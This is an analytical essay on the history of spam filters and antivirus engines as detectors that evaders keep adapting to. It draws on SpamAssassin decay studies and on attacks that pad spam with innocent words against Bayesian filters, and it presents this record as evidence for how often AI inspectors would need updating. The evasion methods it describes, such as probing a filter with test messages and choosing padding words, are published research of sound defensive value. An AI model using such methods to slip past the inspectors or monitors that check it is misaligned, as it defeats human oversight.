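# Spam Filtering and Malware Detection as Long Records of Adversarial Adaptation

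## How spam filters and antivirus engines work, and how evaders respond

A spam filter separates unwanted bulk email from the mail a person wants to read. An antivirus engine checks files and running programs for software that would damage or hijack the computer. Both are detectors, programs that sort items into harmful and harmless. For more than thirty years, both have faced evaders, the people, groups and programs that change what they send or how they act to avoid detection. Companies and researchers have measured much of this contest, including how quickly detectors become less effective without updates and how much the updating costs.

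Those measurements are relevant to a proposal in AI governance for AI inspectors, which are AI systems that check a party's conduct against agreed rules and report violations. A party that means to break the rules has the same reason to study the inspector as a spammer has to study a filter, so the record of spam filtering and malware detection gives some evidence of how often an inspector would need updating.

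### Spam, malware and the money behind them

*Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) defines spam as unwanted communication sent to an indiscriminate target "notwithstanding measures to prevent its delivery", which makes evasion part of the definition. Malware is a broader term for harmful software, including viruses, worms and spyware. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as software or firmware intended to run an unauthorized process that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Explore Terms*, the glossary of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines antivirus software as a program that monitors a computer or network for the major types of malicious code and tries to prevent or contain the damage.

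Sending spam costs so little that Cormack reckons a campaign may be profitable if one recipient in ten thousand responds, or even fewer. This limits what a filter can achieve by blocking alone. If a filter stops 99% of a campaign, the sender needs a hundred times as many messages to reach the same number of readers, and can afford to send them from hijacked computers. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar of revenue therefore came with roughly a hundred dollars of cost to other people, and probably more, since the estimate leaves out costs outside the United States. The antivirus company Kaspersky (2026) still classed 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025 as spam.

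Malware can earn far more per victim. The clearest figures are for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the research company Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025 and expected the total to reach $900 million as it identified more. Only 28% of victims paid. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) gives a lower official figure for 2024, $734 million against the $892 million that Chainalysis eventually traced, but it covers only payments that appear in reports to the US Treasury. Here too, victims lose much more than attackers gain. A single attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did over $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total that Chainalysis had traced for 2025.

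Defenders also face more malicious files than any team of analysts could examine one by one. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) reports an average of 500,000 a day, though this is the vendor's own count and many of the files are presumably variants of the same few programs.

### Signatures, scored rules and learned classifiers

The oldest approach relies on signatures, which are stored patterns, such as sequences of bytes, that identify known pieces of malware. For example, Virus Bulletin (2018) reports that the code of Concept, an early virus that spread through word-processor documents, contained the comment "That's enough to prove my point". A scanner could search every document for that line and catch each unaltered copy, with hardly any risk of flagging a harmless document. But a comment does nothing when a program runs, so anyone could evade this scanner by deleting the line,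 and the virus would work exactly as before.

Email filters have an equivalent, the message fingerprint. The filter computes a short code from the message and looks it up in a shared database of known spam. If the code is an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing one character of the message changes the code completely, and Cormack notes that spammers commonly generate trivially different copies for this reason. Designers therefore look for fingerprints that still match when two messages are nearly identical. Both kinds of signature are also limited because someone must obtain a sample of the malware or spam before anyone can write a signature for it.

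Scored rules can catch messages that nobody has seen before. Each rule is a hand-written test whose result adds to an item's suspicion score, and the filter flags the item when the total passes a threshold. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, had about 800 such rules and a usual threshold of 5 points when Cormack surveyed it. He gives the scores for one message that linked to a site whose name imitated Western Union's, with two v's in place of the w. The message got 1.0 point for lacking a real name in the sender line, 2.0 for the link's .biz ending, and 0.1 for having no addressee line. The link also appeared on two public blocklists, which added 4.1 and 3.0 points and brought the total to 10.2. Without the blocklists' fresh information about that particular web address, the total would have been 3.1, and the filter would have delivered the message.

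A learned classifier replaces most of the hand-written tests with statistics from labelled examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses SpamBayes as a case study. SpamBayes counts how many of a user's spam and legitimate messages contain each word or other token. Suppose "refinance" occurs in 80 of 1,000 spam messages and 2 of 1,000 legitimate ones. Of the 82 messages that contain the word, 80 are spam, so the word gets a score close to 1. The program combines the scores of all the tokens in a new message and compares the result with two thresholds to label the message spam, legitimate or unsure.

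Training such a classifier requires legitimate mail as much as spam, but legitimate mail is private. Brunton's *Spam*, a history of junk messaging, describes several ways researchers tried to get around this, each of which introduced its own distortion. One collection took its legitimate messages from a mailing list for linguists. Filters did misleadingly well on it because discussions of grammar look nothing like spam and not much like the mail in most people's inboxes.

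In practice, products combine these methods. SpamAssassin added a learned component to its rules, and today's antivirus products mix stored signatures with more general tests.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags as harmful, and it can be a worse mistake than missing a harmful one. Cormack once wrote a simple filter to stop a flood of bounced messages. It worked very well, but it also blocked an embassy's reply about a visa application. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful items that it flags.

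Neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate means much without the other. A program that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%. Most detectors compute a score for each item, and whoever runs them can lower the threshold to catch more harmful items, though this also produces more false positives. A fair comparison therefore sets every detector to the same false positive rate, such as 1%, and measures the share of harmful items each one catches.

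A detector with a false positive rate of 1% can flag more harmless files than harmful ones. If 1,000 of 100,000 files are harmful and the detector catches 90% of them, it flags 900 harmful files and 990 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

Of the detector's 1,890 alarms, 900 (47.6%) are correct and 990 are false. Harmless files outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so the small share of harmless files flagged by mistake is larger in number than the harmful files caught. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to 99, and about 90% of the alarms would then be correct.

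Plain accuracy hides all this. The detector in the table judges 98.9% of the files correctly, and a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. Many studies therefore report the F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, which statisticians call precision:

F1 = 2 × (precision × detection rate) / (precision + detection rate)

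In the example this gives 2 × (0.476 × 0.9) / (0.476 + 0.9), or about 0.62. The result is closer to the lower figure than a simple average would be, so a detector must do well on both measures to score well.

F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items, so F1 scores from two studies are comparable only if their mixes are similar. Suppose the same detector is run on 100,000 emails of which 45,000 are spam, roughly the proportion that Kaspersky reports. It now catches 40,500 spam messages and raises 550 false alarms. Almost 99% of its alarms are right and its F1 score is 0.94, although the detector has not changed. The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate does not depend on the mix.

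### The update cycle

When a spammer rewords a campaign or a malware author alters a file and the detector lets it through, there is usually no sign of the failure, so the defender learns of the new evasion only when somebody notices it.

Missed spam is fairly easy to notice because it reaches a person who can report it. Operators also set up spam traps, which are addresses that no legitimate sender has a reason to use, and treat whatever arrives there as spam. Malware may run for a long time before its victim suspects anything. Somebody has to label both spam and malware, and labels contain errors. One researcher whom Cormack cites carefully sorted the same 1,900 messages twice and disagreed with himself on three. Users of Microsoft's Hotmail service mislabelled about 3% of their own messages. Labelling is difficult partly because it depends on context. When Cormack and a colleague labelled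 the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron, they marked betting pools, stock tips and religious mailings as spam, but later suspected that many had been ordinary office mail. Spammers who use a shared filter can also deliberately report legitimate messages as spam to make it unreliable.

For malware, a common source of both specimens and judgements is VirusTotal, a public service that scans submitted files with many antivirus products at once. The Spanish company Hispasec launched it in 2004 with a handful of scanners, and Google bought it in 2012. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, it now runs over 70 scanners and blocklisting services. VirusTotal says it was founded as an exchange in which users submit suspicious files and get back the scanners' results, while antivirus companies get new specimens to help them improve their products. If three products out of seventy flag a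 file, they may have recognized something new before the rest, or all three may be wrong. Often only later scans, after the companies have updated their products, settle the question. This wait between an item's first appearance and a reliable judgement of it is the label delay.

Once a message or file has been labelled, the defender writes a signature or a rule, or retrains the classifier, and then distributes the change everywhere the detector runs. A provider that filters mail on its own servers can do this in one step, but an antivirus company has to reach its customers' machines. Cormack observes that an ideal shared filter would let through only one copy of each spam message, because the first recipient's report would protect everyone else. In practice, delays let more through. If a spammer sends a million copies at an even pace over an hour, and reporting, labelling and updating take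 thirty minutes in total, half a million copies arrive before the update does. If the spammer sends them all within thirty minutes, the update stops none of them. Spammers exploited this delay by sending thousands of messages within a few minutes.

According to Cormack, spammers routinely installed common filters such as SpamAssassin and tested their messages before sending them. Formal, published rules help this testing as much as they help the people who run the filter. Even without a copy of the filter, a sender learns something from whether the mail server rejects a message. When tests show that a message no longer gets through, the spammer changes it, and the cycle starts again.

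Evaders do not always exploit a weakness as soon as it is known. Greylisting, for example, refuses a message at first and asks the sending computer to try again, on the assumption that spammers will not bother. Cormack calls it "trivial to defeat", since a spammer need only resend. Yet by some estimates as many as 80% of spammers at the time did not, because resending cost more than it brought in. Cormack also reports a common belief that filtering methods become obsolete as quickly as they are invented. Greylisting is a reason to doubt that as a general rule, because a known weakness does harm only once exploiting it is profitable.

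### Ordinary drift and deliberate evasion

Detection quality can also fall without any action by an opponent. One cause is concept drift, in which the items a classifier receives change over time and its training data becomes less representative. People start to email about new subjects, and software companies adopt new programming tools that change how harmless files look. Cormack's home-made filter made a second mistake of this sort when a conference management system began sending email on his behalf in a format his rule did not allow for.

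A workable way to tell drift from evasion is to ask whether the change would have happened without the detector. The answer affects what an update can achieve. Drift continues whatever the defender does, so more frequent retraining should reliably keep a classifier closer to current conditions. With evasion, updating faster shortens the life of each technique, but it may also prompt the next one sooner because evaders react to updates.

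The two are hard to separate in the data because both appear as a falling detection rate or a rising number of false positives. Some common tests conceal both. In tenfold cross-validation, researchers shuffle a collection of messages, divide it into ten parts, train the classifier on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat this for each part. Because of the shuffling, the classifier trains on some messages that are newer than those it is tested on. Cormack points out that the method assumes spam does not change over time. To measure decay, the loss of quality in a detector that nobody updates, researchers must keep the items in date order and test only on those that came after the training data.

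Huang and colleagues further divide deliberate attacks into two kinds. In one, the evader alters the items the classifier judges, for instance by disguising the most spam-like words in a message. In the other, called poisoning, the evader corrupts the examples from which the classifier learns. Periodic retraining, the standard remedy for drift, exposes the classifier to poisoning because each round takes in new data that an opponent may have supplied. When Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011, most of the attacks they knew of against spam filters in actual use were of the first kind.

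## Six releases of one spam filter tested on twelve years of spam

SpamAssassin suits a study of decay unusually well because it is open source, and anyone can still download and run its old releases. Since 1998, Bruce Guenter's Spam Archive has stored the mail that reaches a set of spam traps. For *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2,223,353 messages from the archive that arrived between 1998 and early 2010. This let them see how a filter from 2003 would have handled the spam of 2009, and how a filter from 2009 would have handled the spam of 2003.

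The researchers tested only the hand-written rules that examine a message's text and headers. They switched off the blacklists because some past snapshots of those lists no longer exist.

### Rule scores and rule turnover

Many of SpamAssassin's scored rules are simple text patterns. One that Guerra and colleagues quote matches "Vagira", "Vigara", "Viaggra" and "Viaegra", so spammers can avoid it by using other misspellings. Most rules score too few points to reach the usual threshold of 5 on their own. In Apache SpamAssassin's published list of tests for its 2.6 series, text in an unwanted language scored 2.8 points, and a run of eight characters outside the basic Latin set scored 1.5.

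The developers replaced these rules at a considerable rate. The last column below follows from the study's counts.

| Release | Date | Rules | Added | Removed | Previous rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4.3 | October 2002 | 655 | – | – | – |
| 2.6.4 | July 2003 | 591 | 283 | 347 | 47% |
| 3.0.0 | June 2004 | 463 | 187 | 315 | 47% |
| 3.1.0 | June 2005 | 500 | 159 | 122 | 74% |
| 3.2.0 | January 2007 | 636 | 367 | 231 | 54% |
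| 3.3.0 | June 2009 | 475 | 92 | 253 | 60% |

Over the five updates, which spanned almost seven years, the developers added 1,088 rules, about one every two days, and removed 1,268. Irwin and Friedman counted a wider set of tests in *Spam Construction Trends* and found similar turnover, with only 383 of the 795 tests in the 3.1 series remaining in 3.2.

Guerra and colleagues take the removals as evidence that rules had gone out of date. Many probably had, but developers also remove rules that flag legitimate mail, and an archive that contains only spam gives no way to tell the two reasons apart. A rule can also start to produce false positives without any change in spam. The 3.2 series had a rule against messages dated far in the future, which it defined to include 2010. *Apache SpamAssassin Y2K10 Rule Bug* (O'Shea, 2010) warned users that on 1 January 2010 the rule was adding up to 3.6 points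 to most email. A legitimate message given the full 3.6 points needed only 1.4 more to reach the threshold. The project sent out corrected rules the same day.

### How a release loses its fit

To see how well each release fitted the spam of each period, Guerra and colleagues first counted how many of its new rules an average message matched. For five of the six releases, this number fell after the release date. The exception was 3.3.0, which was probably too recent for spammers to have reacted. The number fell more slowly for the rules from 2002 than for the others.

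They then compared the complete rulesets, counting the release with the most matching rules as the "best" for each message. Release 3.2.0 was best for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007, the year it came out. Using total scores instead of match counts gave similar results.

By this measure every release except the oldest did best on spam from the year before it came out, largely because developers can write rules only for spam they have seen. Release 3.2.0 appeared in January 2007, so nearly all the spam its developers had to work with dated from 2006 or earlier. Guerra and colleagues add that spammers began dropping the detected tactics as soon as a release appeared. That may well be true, but rules that fit 2006 closely would fit 2007 less well even if no spammer had reacted to SpamAssassin. The timing also depends on the measure, since counting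 only new rules puts each peak in the release year.

The fall from 65% to 30% is in how often a release was "best" for a message, not in how often it detected spam. A release stops being "best" as soon as another release matches one more rule, even if both flag the message. The release that did best on 2007 spam was 3.3.0, which was not available until 2009. The fall therefore shows how much better developers could do with two more years of spam to study, but not how much spam reached users who installed 3.2.0 in 2007.

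The closure of one spam trap may also complicate the 2006 data. Wang, Irani and Pu used the same archive in 2013 and, in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, repeated Guenter's explanation that the trap caused a spike in the archive's volume in 2006. The trap had a wildcard address, received more and more mail, most of it duplicates, and stopped operating after 2006. If it supplied much of the 2006 sample, its closure would have changed the mix of spam in the archive regardless of what spammers did. Guerra and colleagues do not discuss the trap and attribute the drop to peculiarities of 2006 spam that spammers quickly abandoned. The general decline after release, which appears for five releases, is better evidence of decay than this one pair of figures.

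The faulty date rule may explain a smaller oddity at the end of the record. In 2010, release 3.3.0 was best for 60% of spam, but the share for 3.2.0 had risen again, to more than 15%. The researchers suggest that spammers had noticed a tactic the newer release missed and gone back to it. But the archive's 2010 data covers only January and February, and if the researchers ran 3.2.0 with its original rules, the date rule would have given it an extra match on most messages from those months.

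### Tactics that disappeared and tactics that spread

Guerra and colleagues used the same method to track individual tactics. For each rule, they compared the share of spam that matched it before and after the rule first appeared in one of the six releases. Most tactics became rarer, and some almost vanished, but others became more common. The table gives examples of both.

| What the rule detects | First release with the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
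|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid date | 2.4.3 | 23% | 4% |
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2.6.4 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2.4.3 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2.6.4 | 1% | 5% |
| Greeting typical of a home connection | 3.0.0 | 1% | 7% |
| Greeting made of numbers, like an internet address | 3.2.0 | 2% | 9% |

Five of the ten persistent tactics that the study lists concern the greeting, the line with which a sending computer identifies itself to a mail server. These tactics may have persisted because they are harder to change than others, though this explanation is not from the study. An invalid date is a defect in the mailing program, and fixing it once corrects every later message. A suspicious greeting often means that the message comes from a hijacked home computer. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007)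 reports that at least one operator rented out such machines for $3 a month each. At that price, a spammer could afford to lose many messages to the filter.

Calton Pu and Steve Webb had described both outcomes in 2006. They called a tactic extinct if it declined to zero or nearly zero during their study, and coexisting if spammers kept using it despite detection. By Irwin and Friedman's account, Pu and Webb classed 236 of 495 SpamAssassin tests as extinct, 64 as coexisting, and 195 as "complex" because they fluctuated or mixed the patterns. Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007 and classed 316 tests as extinct, 197 as coexisting and 111 as complex.

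About half the tests went extinct in both studies (48% and 51%), but the coexisting share was 13% in the earlier study and 32% in the later one. That difference may have more to do with how the tests were sorted than with spam. Pu and Webb had not published their sorting method, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which also counts a test as extinct if hardly any message ever matched it. For the same reason, the similarity of the extinct shares could be partly luck.

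It is harder to establish whether detection drove the tactics out. Pu and Webb believed that filters had caused the decline of HTML obfuscation, in which spammers use a web page's formatting codes to disguise words. Guerra and colleagues found that SpamAssassin's rules against it first appeared in release 3.0.0, in 2004, and considered this consistent with the decline. But the decline had begun months earlier, at the end of 2003. Other filters may have detected the tactic before SpamAssassin did. The dates are even weaker evidence for the extinct tactics. Seven of the ten that the study lists correspond to rules in 2.4.3, the oldest release tested, and earlier versions may already have contained those rules. For these tactics the "after" period also lasts more than seven years, long enough for mailing software to change for other reasons.

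Hotmail's records are better evidence of cause because its staff knew when they had begun detecting each trick. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that in 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail replaced ordinary letters with numeric codes that a mail program displays as the same letters. Legitimate senders rarely do this, so the trick was easy to detect, and its share fell to 0% by 2004. Spammers could also split words with invisible formatting in many ways, some hard to detect, and this trick grew from 7% to 15% of spam over the same period. General drift is unlikely to explain why one trick declined while a similar one spread.

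Spammers also began to combine tricks. According to notes on an Apache wiki from a 2004 talk by Microsoft's Geoff Hulten, the average spam message used 1.33 evasion tricks in 2003 and 1.73 in 2004. The share of spam with added harmless links, apparently meant to confuse filters that check web addresses against blocklists, rose from zero to 10%.

Spammers did not respond to every rule this way. In jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005), the SpamAssassin developer Justin Mason followed a rule that detected one format of the marker separating the parts of an email. It matched 17% of the project's spam collection and none of its legitimate mail. The rule was public from May 2004 and worked about as well as ever for the four months before its release. It declined only slowly after that, and a year after publication it still matched a good portion of spam. Mason chose this rule to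 show that some rules last, so we can't infer from it how long rules last on average. It does show that a rule can keep working long after spammers are able to read it. Mason suspected that many spammers used pirated mailing programs and could not get updates, and that SpamAssassin mattered less to them than the filters at AOL, then a very large email provider.

### Old and new spam side by side

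None of the counts so far give the share of spam that each release would have flagged. Guerra and colleagues come closest in their last analysis. They recorded which of the six releases flagged each message at the threshold of 5, then used a clustering algorithm to group messages with similar results. The algorithm also chose the number of groups, which was four. The table shows the percentage of each group that each release flagged. The bottom row is calculated from the other rows as an average weighted by group size.

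| Group | Share of archive | 2.4.3 (2002) | 2.6.4 (2003) | 3.0.0 (2004) | 3.1.0 (2005) | 3.2.0 (2007) | 3.3.0 (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly caught by all | 41% | 57 | 79 | 83 | 88 | 98 | 97 |
| Caught from 3.2.0 on | 36% | 7 | 6 | 2 | 22 | 100 | 99 |
| Caught only by 3.3.0 | 12% | 18 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Mostly missed by all | 11% | 17 | 15 | 2 | 2 | 33 | 0 |
| Whole archive | 100% | 30 | 39 | 35 | 44 | 80 | 87 |

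These percentages understate what the filter could do in use. SpamAssassin's developers set the threshold of 5 for a filter that also consults blocklists, and in the earlier Western Union example, blocklists supplied 7.1 of the 10.2 points. The totals also favour the later releases, because the archive holds far more spam from the later years.

The largest group, 41% of the archive, is spam that even old releases mostly caught. According to the study, these messages probably use well-known techniques and name their products openly, with words like "Viagra" and "Pill" spelled normally. The study suggests that their senders relied on old bulk-mail software or still believed the old methods worked. Those methods may have worked, because spam costs so little to send that the messages only had to reach a few people with poor filters or none. This kind of spam was the most common until about 2004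 and still made up about 20% of the total at the end of the period.

The 36% group then became the most common kind of spam, around 2004. The releases of 2004 and 2005 caught 2% and 22% of it, and no release caught nearly all of it until January 2007, so SpamAssassin's content rules were behind for more than two years on the most common type of spam. This group also remained common after SpamAssassin could detect it, and still made up almost half of all spam in 2010. Together with the older kind, it accounted for roughly 70% of spam that year, and the release current at the time would have flagged nearly all of that on content alone. Most spammers by then were not successfully evading SpamAssassin, though they may have been evading other filters.

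The 12% group stayed below a tenth of all spam until 2007, then grew, and release 3.3.0 caught it in 2009. Guerra and colleagues infer from this and the other groups that the developers concentrated on kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the volume. Four groups are little evidence for a threshold, but a spammer who keeps volume low may escape attention for a long time. The 11% group appeared mainly before 2002. The researchers think an earlier release had caught it, and that the developers dropped the rules once it became rare.

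The table also shows that removing old rules can make a filter miss spam it used to catch. The releases of 2002 and 2003 caught about a fifth of the 12% group, while the next three caught almost none of it. Release 3.2.0 caught a third of the 11% group, and its successor caught none. Research on spam had often assumed a single opponent who keeps improving, and Guerra and colleagues warn that a filter built on that assumption may catch the newest spam but let old spam back in. They propose combining old and new filters. This seems sensible, but they did not test it, and they had no legitimate mail with which to measure the false positives that the old rules would bring back.

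### The dispute over how fast spam changes

In ASRG's *Update from the Analysis & Characterization Group* (2003), a message to the Anti-Spam Research Group's mailing list, Terry Sullivan had already reported on about 2,500 spam messages spanning two and a half years. He concluded that spam does change, "but *very* slowly", and that the nearest thing to volatility was a "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology for long periods of stability with occasional bursts of change. He presented the full argument in "The Myth of Spam Volatility" at a conference at MIT in January 2004.

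He applied principal component analysis to SpamAssassin's test results. This method replaces many measurements with a few weighted combinations that keep as much of the variation between items as possible. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary, two combinations kept 86% of the information. The one that kept 70% did not change over time, while the one that kept 16% changed.

The SpamBayes developer Skip Montanaro (2004) objected on the project's mailing list that 86% of the variation is not 86% of the spam. If his filter had caught only that share, he would have had another 23,000 messages to look through since mid-December. He also noted that the analysis did not address false positives. The spam came from one man, Thomas Juntunen (2004), who had saved his since late 2000 and run it through SpamAssassin 2.6.1 with its default rules. This choice of measurements is also a problem, because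 the test records only traits that already have a rule, and a new tactic without one would not show up as change. Running several releases over the same spam, as Guerra and colleagues later did, partly fixes this.

Wang and colleagues took the opposite view from Sullivan. After studying 5.1 million messages from 1998 to 2013, they called the spam business increasingly "capricious". Business news was the most common topic until 2004, after which the leading topic changed more often. Plain text messages dominated before 2003, coexisted with multi-part messages until 2010, and then became dominant again, reaching more than 80% in the first half of 2013. The average number of computers that relayed a message rose from two to almost eight. But a spammer who switches from software to pills and keeps the same mailing program will match the same rules about dates and greetings, so a new topic does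 not necessarily help spam evade a filter. Wang and colleagues did not run a filter to test whether it did.

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what each side counted. Irwin and Friedman found that an average spam message matched about nine SpamAssassin tests. If spammers remove two of those traits, the tests for them gradually stop matching spam, but the message still matches seven others and may well be flagged. Half of all tactics can disappear this way while old releases still catch a good deal of spam.

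How fast spam changed also depended on the filter. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman describe techniques that worked well on years of Hotmail's past mail, but spammers adapted within a week of deployment. Spammers could open Hotmail accounts and send themselves test messages until one got through, which gave them access to hundreds of millions of users. Mason's rule lasted more than a year in SpamAssassin, which he thought few spammers bothered to study. Cormack reports that spammers routinely tested their messages on it, which suggests that Mason underestimated their interest, though those who tested may have been a minority.

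Faster change did not necessarily make spam harder to catch. When Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman compared old and new learning filters on old and new mail, they found that the age of the mail made no material difference. But filters trained on data a few weeks old did much worse than filters trained on recent data. The researchers could not tell whether spammers were making progress or just rotating through the same techniques.

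Sullivan's conclusion that spam changes "very slowly" does not hold up as a forecast. His sample ended just before the 36% group became the most common kind of spam, and that shift looks like one of the bursts in the punctuated equilibrium he described. Using content rules alone, someone who trusted his conclusion in 2003 and kept that year's release would still have caught 79% of the older spam, but only 6% of the kind that replaced it.

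## Bayesian spam filters and messages padded with innocent words

SpamAssassin's developers had to notice a new tactic before they could write a rule against it. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham proposed a filter that would learn the signs of spam from each user's own mail. He had spent about six months writing rules by hand. A test for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam with 1.2% false positives, but the last few percent were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate mail. He then wrote a filter that counted the words in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and produced no false positives.

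The method predates Graham's work. In *Better Bayesian Filtering* (2003), he credits two papers given at a conference in 1998, though an interviewer for the computing association USENIX credited his essay with kick-starting the idea. Graham was optimistic mainly because such filters "evolve with the spam". When spammers misspell a word, the filter learns the misspelling without anyone writing a rule.

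### How naive Bayes adds up the evidence

Graham's filter is a version of naive Bayes, which treats each word in a message as a separate piece of evidence. The method is "naive" because it ignores any connection between words, such as the tendency of "special" and "offers" to appear together. For each word, the filter compares how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, takes the logarithm of the ratio, and adds up the results:

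score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and the term before the sum accounts for how much of all mail is spam. In the earlier example, "refinance" occurred in 8% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail. The ratio is 40, so the word adds the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.7, to the score. A word that is equally common in both kinds of mail adds nothing, and a word that is more common in legitimate mail lowers the score.

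Suppose a message scores +3.0, which means odds of about 20 to 1 that it is spam, and the filter flags anything that scores 0 or more. The spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds ordinary words worth −0.1 each, which are about 10% more common in legitimate mail than in spam. Thirty of these words lower the score to 0, which the filter still flags, so the spammer needs 31. With words worth −0.5 each, which are about 65% more common in legitimate mail, the spammer needs only seven.

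The spammer therefore mainly needs to find out which words a particular filter treats as innocent. Graham thought this would be very hard if everyone had a personal filter. He often received email about the programming language Lisp and had never received spam that mentioned it, so he called the word "a kind of password" for writing to him. His filter also used only the fifteen words in a message whose probabilities were furthest from neutral, so a spammer could not get past it by adding mildly innocent words.

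One spam message got past Graham's filter by luck. It contained the programming terms "perl", "python", "tcl" and "scripting", and "morris", the name of a friend. Each had a spam probability of 0.01 in his database, or log-odds of about −4.6, so the five words together contributed −23. The three suspicious words among the fifteen, "guarantee", "cgi" and "prices", contributed only about +10. Graham pointed out that the five words would have been neutral for the average user.

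A year later, Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that he was still catching over 99.7% of spam. Spammers had begun to add random dictionary words and passages from books or news articles, but neither helped them much. Most of the random words had never occurred in his mail, and the borrowed passages did not resemble the mail he got. Randomly generated sender names made the spam easier to catch, because none of the strangers who sent him legitimate mail were called Krystal or Louella.

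### Guessing the innocent words

Researchers soon tested padding more systematically. John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian filter, at a conference at MIT in 2004 and described them in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

In the other test, Graham-Cumming gave the spammer feedback. Each message contained a web bug, a remote image that loads when someone opens the message, which shows the sender that it arrived. He used these results to train a second Bayesian filter to recognize which added words helped spam get through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. He considered the attack impractical, and a mail program can prevent it by not loading remote images.

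SpamBayes developer Skip Montanaro suggested that a spammer could find a victim's personal words more easily by collecting them from web pages and mailing lists where the victim's address appeared. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried this on himself. About 40% of the uncommon words near his address were "pure ham", meaning that his filter associated them only with legitimate mail. The technique worked less well than feedback, but it undermines Graham's argument that spammers can't know a person's innocent words, at least for people who write a lot in public.

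In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu tested padding words less tailored to the recipient. They trained two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. They then took one short advertisement for anti-spyware software, which both filters caught, and added between 10 and 400 words to it. The words came either from a dictionary or from a list of common English words with the spam-like ones removed. They generated 1,000 versions for each length. The table shows how SpamBayes labelled them.

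| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

About 100 common words were enough to make SpamBayes accept the message. Graham-Cumming puts the number at 50, but with 50 added, SpamBayes labelled almost every version "unsure", so the outcome would depend on how the user handles such mail. Adding the original advertisement to the training data helped only slightly, as SpamBayes still accepted 735 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common words. CRM114 caught every version of both kinds, and common words pushed its scores further towards spam.

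These results come from one advertisement, and critics objected that the test messages had very little header information. Real headers give a Bayesian filter a good deal of evidence that added words would have to outweigh, so getting past SpamBayes in ordinary use may take more than 100 words. The success of dictionary words also contradicts Graham-Cumming's result. Wittel and Wu suggest that the training mail or the scoring methods may explain the difference.

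### What feedback is worth

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages from the first week of May 2004. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, also known as logistic regression. Both methods add up word weights, but maximum entropy adjusts all the weights together to separate the labelled spam from the legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%, which they thought partly reflected users' labelling errors.

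They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. A spammer without feedback had to guess, and could choose words that are common in ordinary English or words that are much more common there than in spam. Anyone can estimate these frequencies from public text collections. A spammer with feedback could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked. The spammer first changed a message one word at a time until a single word decided whether the filter blocked it. Adding other words to this borderline message then showed which ones the filter treated as innocent. A longer version also ranked them.

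| How the spammer chose words | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Common in English, best text collection | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Common in English but rarer in spam, best text collection | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Innocent words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Most innocent words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

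The table omits random dictionary words because no number of them would have gotten a message past the filter. On average they made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already used them.

By these figures, sending a few thousand test messages cut the padding a spammer needed by about half against naive Bayes and by almost seven-eighths against maximum entropy. Finding the best words halved the padding again but took roughly 15 to 20 times as many tests.

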